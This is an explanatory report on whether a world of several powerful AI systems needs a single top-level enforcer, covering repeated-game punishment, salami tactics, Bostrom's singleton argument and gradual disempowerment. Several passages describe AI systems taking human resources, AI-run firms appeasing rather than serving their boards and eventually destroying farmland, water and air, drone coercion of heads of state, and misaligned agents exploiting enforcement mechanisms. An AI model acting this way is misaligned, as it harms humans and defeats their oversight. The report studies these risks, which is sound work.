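# Punishing defectors in a world of many powerful AIs: is a single top-level enforcer needed?

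## The question and the basic terms

In a multipolar world, several independent agents hold great power and none can dictate to the rest. States have mostly lived in such a world. Some researchers expect advanced AI to produce a new version, with several AI systems of roughly equal strength, each acting for a firm, a state or itself. The question is whether such a world can stay good for humans without a single robust body that punishes rule-breakers and, if not, how it would decay.

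Opinions differ on whether humans should want a multipolar world. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer it to a world under one superintelligence. They suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single ruling AI would then have a ten percent chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They add that humans could become civilian casualties if the AIs fight one another for long. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a slower danger. Competition may push even well-meaning AIs to drop their concern for humans, because AIs that spend resources on people grow more slowly than those that do not. It also argues that a population of mostly well-behaved AIs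 could contain a single rogue, provided attack is not much easier than defence. Even if that condition holds, it remains unclear who would contain the rogue and what reason they would have to do so.

Suppose that four AI systems run most of the world's industry, research and defence. Each could badly damage any other, but none could defeat the other three. Humans still own land, power plants and shares, but they would lose a fight against any one of the four. Rules protect humans by requiring the AI systems to pay for what they take, not harm people, and leave elections and courts alone. One system then begins to draw electricity from a human-owned grid without paying. The other three lose little or nothing. One or more parties have to notice this, decide that it breaks a rule, and make it unprofitable.

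The system that takes the electricity is a defector, an agent that breaks a rule or agreement for its own gain while others keep to it. A sanction is any loss that others impose on a defector, from refused trade to removal. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) gives examples that would suit an AI: fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond that the AI posted for good behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds penalties in the reward signal from which an agent learns and exclusion from the network through which agents interact, with heavier sanctions for repeated or better-proven violations. Some of these sanctions require considerable control over the agent. A penalty in the reward signal, for example, works only if someone else can influence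 the agent's training, which four rival powers would be unlikely to allow each other to do.

A top-level enforcer is one body, or one unified arrangement, that can punish every other agent and that none can defy. Without one, enforcement is decentralised, and the agents punish defectors themselves. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the related term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This term is broader and can cover even a moral code that enforces itself.

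In this report, "good for humans" means that humans keep resources, safety and a say. They own or earn enough to live well, other agents do not kill or coerce them, and they have real influence over decisions that affect them. Humans can have some of these without the others. For example, a population that AI systems feed and guard but never consult has resources and safety but no say. A formal veto is not enough to give people a say. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that people need the skills, information and engagement to use the authority they hold.

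### Cooperation without an enforcer

The best reason to think a top-level enforcer might be unnecessary comes from the theory of repeated games, whose standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate (keep the rules) or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R = 3. If both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In a single encounter, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two self-interested agents therefore end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

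Repetition changes this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose both agents follow a simple plan: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that always cooperates collects 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

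3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For payoffs in general the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what the defector gains today. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from a successful betrayal and the payoff under punishment. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* works through the same payoffs on either side of the threshold. Against an opponent that never forgives, constant defection averages 4 per round when δ is 1/4 and only 2 when δ is 3/4, while cooperation averages 3 in both cases. δ can also be read as the chance that another round takes place. At the threshold of 0.5, the agents expect just two rounds in total, so cooperation doesn't require a long expected future.

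In the Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) describes repetition as a kind of enforcement mechanism because it stabilizes outcomes that would otherwise need a contract and a court. Aumann's example shows how much the condition depends on the size of the temptation. One player can give both players 10, or take 100 and leave the other 1. The other can respond by cancelling the division, so that both get nothing. With T = 100, R = 10 and P = 0, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9. An AI system with a chance to seize most of what humans own faces a similarly large temptation. Patience might help, and Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient. But patience won't help if the seizure leaves the defector so strong that nobody can punish it afterwards.

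### What weakens it

The calculation assumes that there are only two agents, that each sees every move the other makes, and that they can hurt each other about equally. None of these assumptions holds in the four-power world.

Withdrawing cooperation is a poorly targeted punishment when there are many players. Suppose that all four AI systems and the humans contribute to a common defence against computer attacks, and one system stops contributing. If the others stop too, they punish themselves as well as the defector. *When Punishment Pays*, a study of punishment in groups, gives this as the reason reciprocity works in pairs and breaks down in larger groups. Large groups need sanctions that fall only on the defector, and someone has to organise them.

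Hidden defection raises the threshold. If the payoffs stay the same but the victim notices each defection only with probability q, the defector goes on collecting 5 until the victim finds out, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)). With certain detection the threshold is 0.5, as before. If the victim notices one defection in four, it is 0.8, and if one in ten, about 0.91. To punish a defection, the victim must also be able to tell who was responsible and recognize them later. Trivedi and colleagues argue that cooperation under competitive pressure depends on repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and that AI deployment often doesn't provide them because agents act anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or run them through shell entities that obscure who is accountable.

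The most important departure here is a victim too weak to retaliate, which in the formula means a high P. If human retaliation can lower the defector's payoff only from 5 to 2.5, the threshold is 0.8. If it can lower the payoff only to 3, the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Thompson models the extreme case, in which an AI wants zinc that humans own and can undo any sanction they attempt. Humans who tried to punish it would lose both the zinc and the resources they used in the attempt, so they never try. They can still protect themselves by moving production to a rival's area if equally strong AIs control areas nearby, and a patient AI then takes only as much as will not drive them away. This avoids catastrophe, but humans still lose part of what they make without compensation, and the protection disappears if the AIs collude or humans cannot move.

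The general theorem doesn't protect weak parties either. In Aumann's statement, repetition can sustain any outcome so long as no player could guarantee itself something better. A weak player can guarantee itself very little, so many outcomes that are bad for it meet this condition. Repeated dealings might keep peace among the four AI systems for a long time while humans get almost nothing.

### Who pays for punishment

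Humans who cannot retaliate need others to do it for them, but a punisher loses trade, diverts effort and risks a counter-attack. Second-order free riding means following the rules while leaving the punishment of defectors to others. This repeats the original problem because, as *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) explains, a system of sanctions is itself a public good, so it invites free riders.

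*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the fixed order that this decline then follows in evolving populations. Agents that cooperate but do not punish do slightly better than agents that do both, so over time they displace the punishers. Once punishers are rare, plain defectors can return unchecked. Some models of AI populations have a tipping point, a share of defectors above which they spread and below which they die out. The decline can be nearly invisible until late, because every agent may still be keeping the rules after most are no longer willing to enforce them.

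Aumann's theoretical answer is to punish any player who fails to carry out a punishment, and anyone who lets that failure pass. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not bribe a policeman for fear of being reported, and a policeman who does not take the bribe for the same reason. The threat is then credible at every stage, because carrying it out is always better for the player than shirking. This solves the problem for two players who observe everything. Among many agents, somebody has to see who failed to punish, tell whether that agent was unwilling or unable, and bear the burden of the next sanction. Each of these is harder to observe than the original theft.

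### Erosion in small steps

Even agents willing to punish may find that no single violation is worth punishing. Suppose one AI system commits ten violations. Each causes the others a loss of 1, and punishing any one of them would cause a loss of 3. If the others consider each violation separately, they punish none and lose 10 in total. Thompson's model contains the same condition for a single theft: a threatened sanction is credible only if imposing it would hurt the punisher less than tolerating the harm. Thompson concludes that humanity might tolerate some offences by AIs, as societies tolerate some crime. That is reasonable for one offence, but less reassuring when the offender can choose the size of each offence and repeat it.

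Even if punishing the first violation would prevent the other nine, a party that punishes alone can lose more than it saves. Together, the three remaining AI systems and the humans would lose 3 by punishing and save 9. But if the losses from violations are divided equally among these four parties, each saves only 2.25, which is less than the 3 it would lose by punishing. Each would rather that another party acted. If humans bear the whole loss from violations, the three AI systems save nothing by punishing, and the humans, the only party with a good reason to punish, are too weak to do it.

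In step-by-step erosion, humans lose wealth, influence or protection through successive changes, each too small or too profitable for anyone to stop. The older name for the deliberate version is salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten domestic rivals by getting them to cut off their own parties slice by slice. The classic analysis is by the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He begins with a child whose parents have forbidden it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and before long the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight.

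Schelling argues that almost every commitment is vague in its details, because nobody can define it exactly and nobody starts a war over a few drunken soldiers who stray across a border. The commitment does not operate below some unclear threshold. An intruder can test for that threshold, call the trespass an accident if it meets resistance, and treat it as a precedent if it does not. Small violations of a truce then grow into large ones without any single violation forcing the other side to act.

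Schelling also notes that the tactic sometimes fails, as it did for the Soviet Union in Cuba, and suggests defending against it with a reputation for occasionally and unpredictably reacting to things one could have let pass. In the example above, a punisher that responded to one violation in five at random would lose an average of 0.6 per violation by punishing, less than the harm of 1. This would deter any offender that would lose more than five times as much from a sanction as it would gain from a violation. But when a violation is selected for punishment, the punisher must still accept a loss of 3 to respond to a harm of 1, as before.

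### Four arrangements

A multipolar world can divide the work of noticing, judging and punishing in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who detects | Who judges | Who punishes | Position of the weakest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each victim retaliates | The victim | The victim | The victim | Has only its own strength |
| The group punishes jointly | Any member | The members | Many members at once | Safe if stronger agents will bear the cost |
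| A shared judge rules, others punish | Whoever brings a complaint | A court or panel | The victim or other members | Can win a ruling it has no means to enforce |
| One body does everything | The body | The body | The body | Depends on what the body wants |

Under victim retaliation, the injured party punishes the defector itself. This is how punishment works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and, in Aumann's reading, how it worked in the Cold War. It suits parties of roughly equal power. Joint punishment, in which several parties punish the defector together, could also protect humans who are too weak to retaliate alone, but it is the arrangement most vulnerable to second-order free riding, in which parties leave the punishing to others.

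A shared judge can clarify what counts as defection. Once a court has ruled that not paying for electricity is theft, the defector can no longer pass it off as a misunderstanding, and the other agents know that they are all reacting to the same thing. Trivedi and colleagues call for similar digital institutions that classify AI agents' behaviour publicly and fast enough to keep up with them. However, the ruling does not reduce the bill of 3, and agents may also misuse it against competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) report experiments in which misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do so. Mechanisms held up better when they tracked each agent's reliability over time and raised the penalty for repeated misbehaviour.

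A single body can routinely punish small violations, without waiting for any one agent to find it worthwhile. Aumann ends the lecture with Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares, and observes that this presupposes a central authority that they all recognise. Without one, the nations may still have peace, but they have to keep their swords. Under a top-level enforcer, the four AI systems could give up their own means of punishment, but then nobody could sanction the enforcer.

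## Bostrom's case for a single highest authority

The system that took electricity without paying broke a rule, but competition can also harm people when every agent keeps the rules. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) builds the case for a single highest authority, or singleton, on that possibility. Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution will go on producing better things because it has already produced minds and civilisations. Humans would see past success even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, because those planets would have no observers. Bostrom argues that if free competition would by default eliminate what makes life worthwhile, only a singleton could prevent it, but sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that condition.

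### What free competition selects for

Free competition selects for whatever spreads best. People today can largely ignore this, because few of them try to have as many children as they could, and a child needs about fifteen years to mature. A mind that runs on a computer would face neither limit. Bostrom mostly discusses uploads, which are simulations of particular human brains, but the same holds for AI systems. Copies are adults from the start, so a population could double in days. Resources can't keep up, because an unrestrained population grows exponentially, while even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains new resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Income per mind then falls towards subsistence, and minds that spend on anything besides copying themselves leave fewer copies.

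Whatever spreads best may lack consciousness, leisure or joy, as two scenarios illustrate. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads begin to hire specialist modules for parts of their thinking. They buy arithmetic from one supplier and language from another, and eventually an executive module makes their personal decisions. Uploads that insist on thinking for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy ends up very wealthy and full of structures more intricate than any that exist today, but possibly with no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth.

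In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Humour, love, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The fittest worker of the future might instead do non-stop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive by serving as a signal, as a peacock's tail signals its owner's health. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and digital minds may reproduce without sex. An auditor could certify strength or wealth using fewer resources than a display would. And some signals that use up resources have no value in themselves, such as the destruction of property at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest.

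Agents with such interests can lose in absolute or relative terms. Suppose two powers start out equal, but one reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent per period, while the other spends a little on human happiness and grows by 9 percent. After 100 periods, the slower power is over 5,000 times richer than it was, but it holds only 29 percent of the total. After 500 periods, which is less than ten years if a period is a week, it holds about 1 percent. Bostrom would call this outcome a disaster even if nobody ever robbed the slower power, because most of the resources would go to worthless ends. Humans also lose influence as their share shrinks.

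### Why control would need a singleton

Error-correcting codes would prevent accidental changes when minds copy themselves, but they would not be enough to stop purely competitive agents from arising. New motives can also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and some people alive now would happily copy themselves and outsource their thinking if they could. Bostrom therefore considers changing the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their capacity for a worthwhile life. It could let purely competitive agents remain, since they might do useful work, as long as they did not displace the others.

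Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market could do this unaided, even though people who value joyful lives can pay for them. First, efficient agents might rob the others, in one coup, through a series of minor assaults, or by influencing legislation. This is the step-by-step erosion described above, and preventing it requires an enforcer of property rights. Second, values may drift as minds change and reproduce. Third, the survival of worthwhile lives into the distant future is a public good, so everyone who wants it may leave others to pay for it.

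A single state or AI power that imposed the tax would grow more slowly than rivals that did not. In the example above, the tax accounts for the slower power's missing percentage point. Even if the power suppressed selection at home, it would still face selection among powers. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax long before it fell behind. Only an authority without external competitors could keep the tax indefinitely, which is why Bostrom concludes that controlling evolution requires a singleton.

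War among many powers might also produce a singleton. The sides would not necessarily divide by values, so agents that care about worthwhile lives could bargain for places in the winning coalition. If mind-scanning made permanent commitments possible, the coalition could commit never to expel them. But a coalition that can enforce basic laws on all its members is already a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war. Humans would also need something to bargain with, which they may not have if the AI powers don't need them.

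### How little a singleton has to be

In *What is a Singleton?*, the highest agency Bostrom describes can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world republic or a dictatorship could have these powers. So could a superintelligent machine, which could be almost undetectable in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions. The 2004 paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers to these examples.

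A self-enforcing moral code would require its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society. The claim that a singleton is needed is therefore much weaker than a call for world government, since decentralised enforcement could be enough if it covers everyone and does not break down. But the code works by exclusion, so it would do little to restrain an agent that can take what it wants by force, or one that pursues only power and that no threat can deter.

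Such a broad definition makes the argument harder to refute but less informative. Bostrom describes the ability to solve global coordination problems as the one essential property that all singletons share, so the claim that only a singleton can solve them is close to true by definition. Two substantive claims remain. The first is that partial coverage is not enough. If three of the four AI systems tax themselves to support humans and the fourth does not, the fourth gains on them every year. The second is that the arrangement has to withstand changes from within as well as rivals outside.

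Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve four problems. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they do not lead to war. It could prevent a race into space in which colonisers use up most of the available resources to travel faster. It could reshape evolutionary pressures. And it could stop one state or group from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else. The group with the lead might become a singleton, but a singleton that already existed could have divided the gains more equally.

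The main drawback of a singleton is that if it is bad, the whole civilisation is bad. Today a badly run state loses ground to its competitors. Its people emigrate, foreign ideas reach those who stay, and other states may intervene. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and surveillance and mind-control technology could make it permanent. Bostrom also lists extra bureaucracy and the danger that someone will try to create a singleton by force against powerful opponents.

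The economist Robin Hanson adds in *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias that many systems decay with time, and that global governance may cause the entire world system to decay at once. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he worries more about a world government that works well and has bad values. Despite these dangers, Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to come about eventually. The 2004 paper leaves open whether anyone should promote one now.

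### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), Assadi asks more systematically what could stop competition from deciding the future. An evolutionary future is one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The historical model is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, but no band could have prevented the change by refusing to farm.

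In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that this history is a plausible reconstruction and that the farmers left no record of their preferences. Modern societies also survive despite a good deal of uncompetitive behaviour. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. The first is that income per head cannot rise for ever if there is a limit to the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield. The second is that technology now changes too fast for selection to eliminate practices that do badly at any given level of technology, but selection may eliminate them if change slows.

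Any of three conditions could stop the process:

- **World government.** One government with a monopoly on legitimate force could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. Present global bodies have much weaker sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it finds to be seeking weapons.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent powers could agree on limits and enforce them on one another.
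- **Strong defensive advantage.** If attack is hard enough, each power can ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

The standard example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and each moved along one spot a day. They needed no outside police force because a fisher who found someone else in the day's spot had an obvious reason to object, and the two were about equally strong. Humans might notice an AI power's trespass just as quickly, but they could do much less about it.

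Another obstacle is that rivals may be unable to commit to a deal. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources in that proportion and avoid the war, but the first country would then be stronger and could make new demands. Holding assets in escrow might help, as might "treaty bots", machines that rival powers build together to enforce an agreement. But the rivals would have to trust the shared code. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

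Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a more thorough version. Two countries could align all their military and law-enforcement AI systems with a treaty, if each could verify the other's systems. If every power joined, they would have a top-level enforcer without a world government.

Two of the three conditions are thus compatible with Bostrom's claim, because a world government is a singleton and so is a group of powers that reliably coordinates on everything important. Assadi admits the line between the two is blurred, and cannot say whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation. The third condition, defensive advantage, is the exception because it removes the need to coordinate.

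### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a world government is 0.3, that the probability of strong coordination without a world government is 0.4, and that the probability of a strong defensive advantage without either is 0.5. The chance that none holds is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. Assadi uses the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and does not defend particular estimates. Someone who gave each condition a probability of 0.8 would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

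The figure of 0.21 assumes that humanity does not first go extinct or lose control to AI. A 10 percent chance that either happens would lower the bound to 0.189. But a condition can hold without stopping competition, since a world government might do nothing or collapse. If that happened in a quarter of the cases where at least one condition held, the total without the 10 percent adjustment would be 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.25, or about 0.41.

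Neither figure is the probability of a bad outcome for humans. Assadi defines an evolutionary future by the absence of choice and leaves open how good it would be. The choice belongs to whichever actors are dominant before the competition begins, so four AI powers that coordinated perfectly among themselves would avoid an evolutionary future even if they agreed to give humans nothing.

### Defence in place of punishment

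Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability p, gains V if it succeeds, and loses c whether it succeeds or not. Attacking is worthwhile when pV is greater than c. If others impose a sanction L with probability s, pV must be greater than c + sL. If V is 100, p is 0.5 and c is 5, the expected gain is 50, so others must threaten an expected loss of at least 45 to prevent the attack. If better defences reduce p to 0.02, the expected gain falls to 2, which is less than c, so attacking is not worthwhile even when s is zero. Nobody then has to judge or punish the attacker, so second-order free riding does no harm.

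In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi gives the example of five states whose technology makes it practically impossible for them to attack one another. Another example is a world in which every state has a bomb that could destroy everything. This second example relies on retaliation, and a state that lost one province would be unlikely to blow up the world over it.

Defence might also let good values survive a race. In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, the researcher Carl Shulman compares two civilisations that settle the universe from neighbouring starting points. The Locusts care only about expansion. The Eudaimonians want happy lives, but postpone them until they reach the most distant galaxies they can. Their probes carry slightly more data, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts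 had travelled 10 billion light-years. Because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go, the gap never grows large enough to matter.

If that is right, agents with good values need not lose, and Bostrom's starting assumption is too pessimistic about patient agents. Commenters on the post point out that the plan requires considerable foresight and self-control, and that the Eudaimonians must be able to defend their holdings afterwards. The plan is also bad for people alive during the race, because an AI power that cared about humans but postponed all non-competitive spending would treat them much as a Locust would until the race ended.

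It is unclear whether defence will have the advantage. Attackers in space might be visible from far away, but fast projectiles could arrive from any direction. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until new weapons overcame them, though an advantage that exists once technology reaches its limits could last indefinitely.

A strong defence can protect the weak if it does not depend on their own strength. Assadi suggests the example of the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Humans in the four-power world have no such barrier, since they live among the AI systems and use the same power grids and networks. AI would probably also run whatever defences they had. Assadi has since argued that AIs might respect human property for reasons of their own, which would help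 people even without a barrier.

Good defences would protect only what humans already held. Forethought points out that the initial allocation of resources becomes unusually important when nobody can take anything by force, because it may last for ever. Unclaimed resources are a separate problem. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country could come to dominate economically by taking the rest. Very fast growth could also let the leading country eventually produce over 99 percent of global output, though Forethought expects this only if that country tried hard. An AI power could do the same without attacking anyone, and humans would then keep their land but lose most of their influence.

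Strong defence would also protect an AI power that mistreated the humans inside its own borders. The other three could not force their way in, so their only sanction would be to stop trading with it. The humans could try to leave, but the power could close its border.

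## Erosion without an identifiable defector

Others can condemn a power that mistreats the people inside its borders, but humans might also lose ground when nobody takes anything by force or breaks any rule. Bostrom's argument about free competition allowed for this, but it concerned a distant future of minds that copy themselves. Two more recent accounts start from ordinary firms and governments that use AI in their work. If these accounts are right, humans could lose control even if an enforcer punished every breach.

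### The production web

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of short stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, firm or machine is the cause. The main story begins when competing technology companies sell a software assistant that studies a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry, and some firms even replace their chief executives with it.

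The most automated firms close deals faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a network that needs no outside input. Critch calls this the production web. One firm in it develops a version of the assistant that can do engineering, including upgrading the assistant itself. Within a few years, most of these firms replace all their workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

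At first, people do very well out of this, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production in its industry, but its true objectives are in a huge set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer follow transactions through paper records. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". An antitrust lawsuit would probably fail, because the law judges firms by whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting more for less.

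By the time people are sure that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. Eventually they use up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

It is hard to find a defector in this story before the last stage. Firms may legally buy software, cut prices and pay people to retire. Ruining the air and water would break many existing laws, but by then nobody could enforce them.

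Critch varies the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Shutting the firms down would mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, three AI-run organisations that are covering the planet with factories avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth into three sectors. Repeated dealings can sustain this kind of peace among AI powers, but it does nothing for humans. This version does include an obvious breach, since armed drones are used to pressure some heads of state to give up their nuclear weapons.

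Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Similarly, correcting or closing one firm achieves little if another takes its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and build AIs that strongly prefer not to marginalise humans. He adds that defining that level will take more work.

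### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story works only if the AIs are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their owners want. Shareholders want to benefit from their company. An AI chief executive with the same aim would make as much money as it could, hand over the proceeds on request, and work hard to secure food and oxygen if they ran short. If many firms were heading for a disaster none of them wanted, the AI would explain this to its board and ask the humans to help avoid it. Christiano accepts that such an AI might still fail to reach a deal with its rivals.

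Critch answered that boards would give up the conversations in which they might hear such a warning. At first the AI executive meets its board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but a company whose board stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

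Christiano sees an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want as a central example of misalignment. He and Critch disagree partly about what "alignment" means, because Critch treats it as a matter of degree. Critch points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. But that comparison applies only if small errors accumulate without correction, and the purpose of the meetings is to correct them. Much therefore depends on how much effort the meetings take. A firm loses little by keeping them if a few people can do the job in a couple of days, but competition will probably end them if they take as much effort as training the AI did.

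The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma, but a firm that drops the meetings is not a defector, because no rule or agreement requires it to hold them. If the boards had agreed to keep the meetings, a firm that dropped them would be breaking the agreement and the others could punish it. Critch mentions antitrust law as one reason they might never agree. Such an agreement could be illegal even though it would protect people.

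Christiano also doubts that firms would gain much by ignoring human values. Suppose owners save and reinvest 99 percent of their income on average, and one owner saves only 95 percent. Christiano estimates that this owner's share of total wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. Critch agrees that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but worries about the early years. Firms that care only about power might gain an edge too small to alarm regulators, and rivals would then copy their culture. Critch's case is weakest on where this edge would come from. When Christiano asked, Critch suggested that groups with simple, shared aims cooperate more easily. Christiano objected that competing firms would still charge one another as much as they could, whatever aims they shared.

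Carl Shulman, who proposed the race between the Locusts and the Eudaimonians, expected governments to intervene. A handful of powerful countries control most of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much smaller threats than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10 percent or more, compared with at most about 3 percent for a takeover by a single power. Shulman's argument is strong when the leaders' own lives are at stake, but weaker if the population would end up comfortable with no say, because the leaders might expect to benefit.

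### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues give a more general account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that requires no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems have needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and run offices. Even a dictator has to keep most of the population alive and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but it disappears once machines do the work. Votes and purchases then lose much of their force too.

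The same argument applies to culture. Tom Davidson, who is critical of the paper overall, praises this part of it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the past, a culture could not spread far if it left people unable to work, because a society that adopted it would fail. When AI does the work, a culture can make people helpless while the economy keeps growing.

Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others. Suppose a government raises 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and employers start to automate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents that work alone. Eventually taxes on work bring in only 20 percent of revenue, and most of the rest comes from AI companies' profits. A general strike that would once have cut off 80 percent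 of the government's revenue now cuts off 20 percent. If AI also runs the police and the tax office, the government can manage without the strikers' cooperation as well. Ministers who have to choose between schools and power plants for data centres also have a financial reason to choose the power plants, because they bring in more revenue.

The AI companies can now pay for most of the country's news and entertainment, and people without jobs spend more of the day with AI companions. Without anyone having to lie to them, many come to believe that human officials are slow and make mistakes, which by this time is often true. Parliament then repeals a law under which a human official had to approve company mergers and benefit decisions, and most voters don't mind. Companies and ministries automate more of the remaining jobs, and the share of revenue from work falls again. People enter the next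 dispute with less bargaining power, even though every step is legal and some are popular.

People may still be numerous and prosperous at the end of this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they could keep formal authority after losing real influence, and counts the disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives three reasons they might not be able to regain it. Only more AI can keep up with AI-run operations, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential infrastructure comes to depend so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse.

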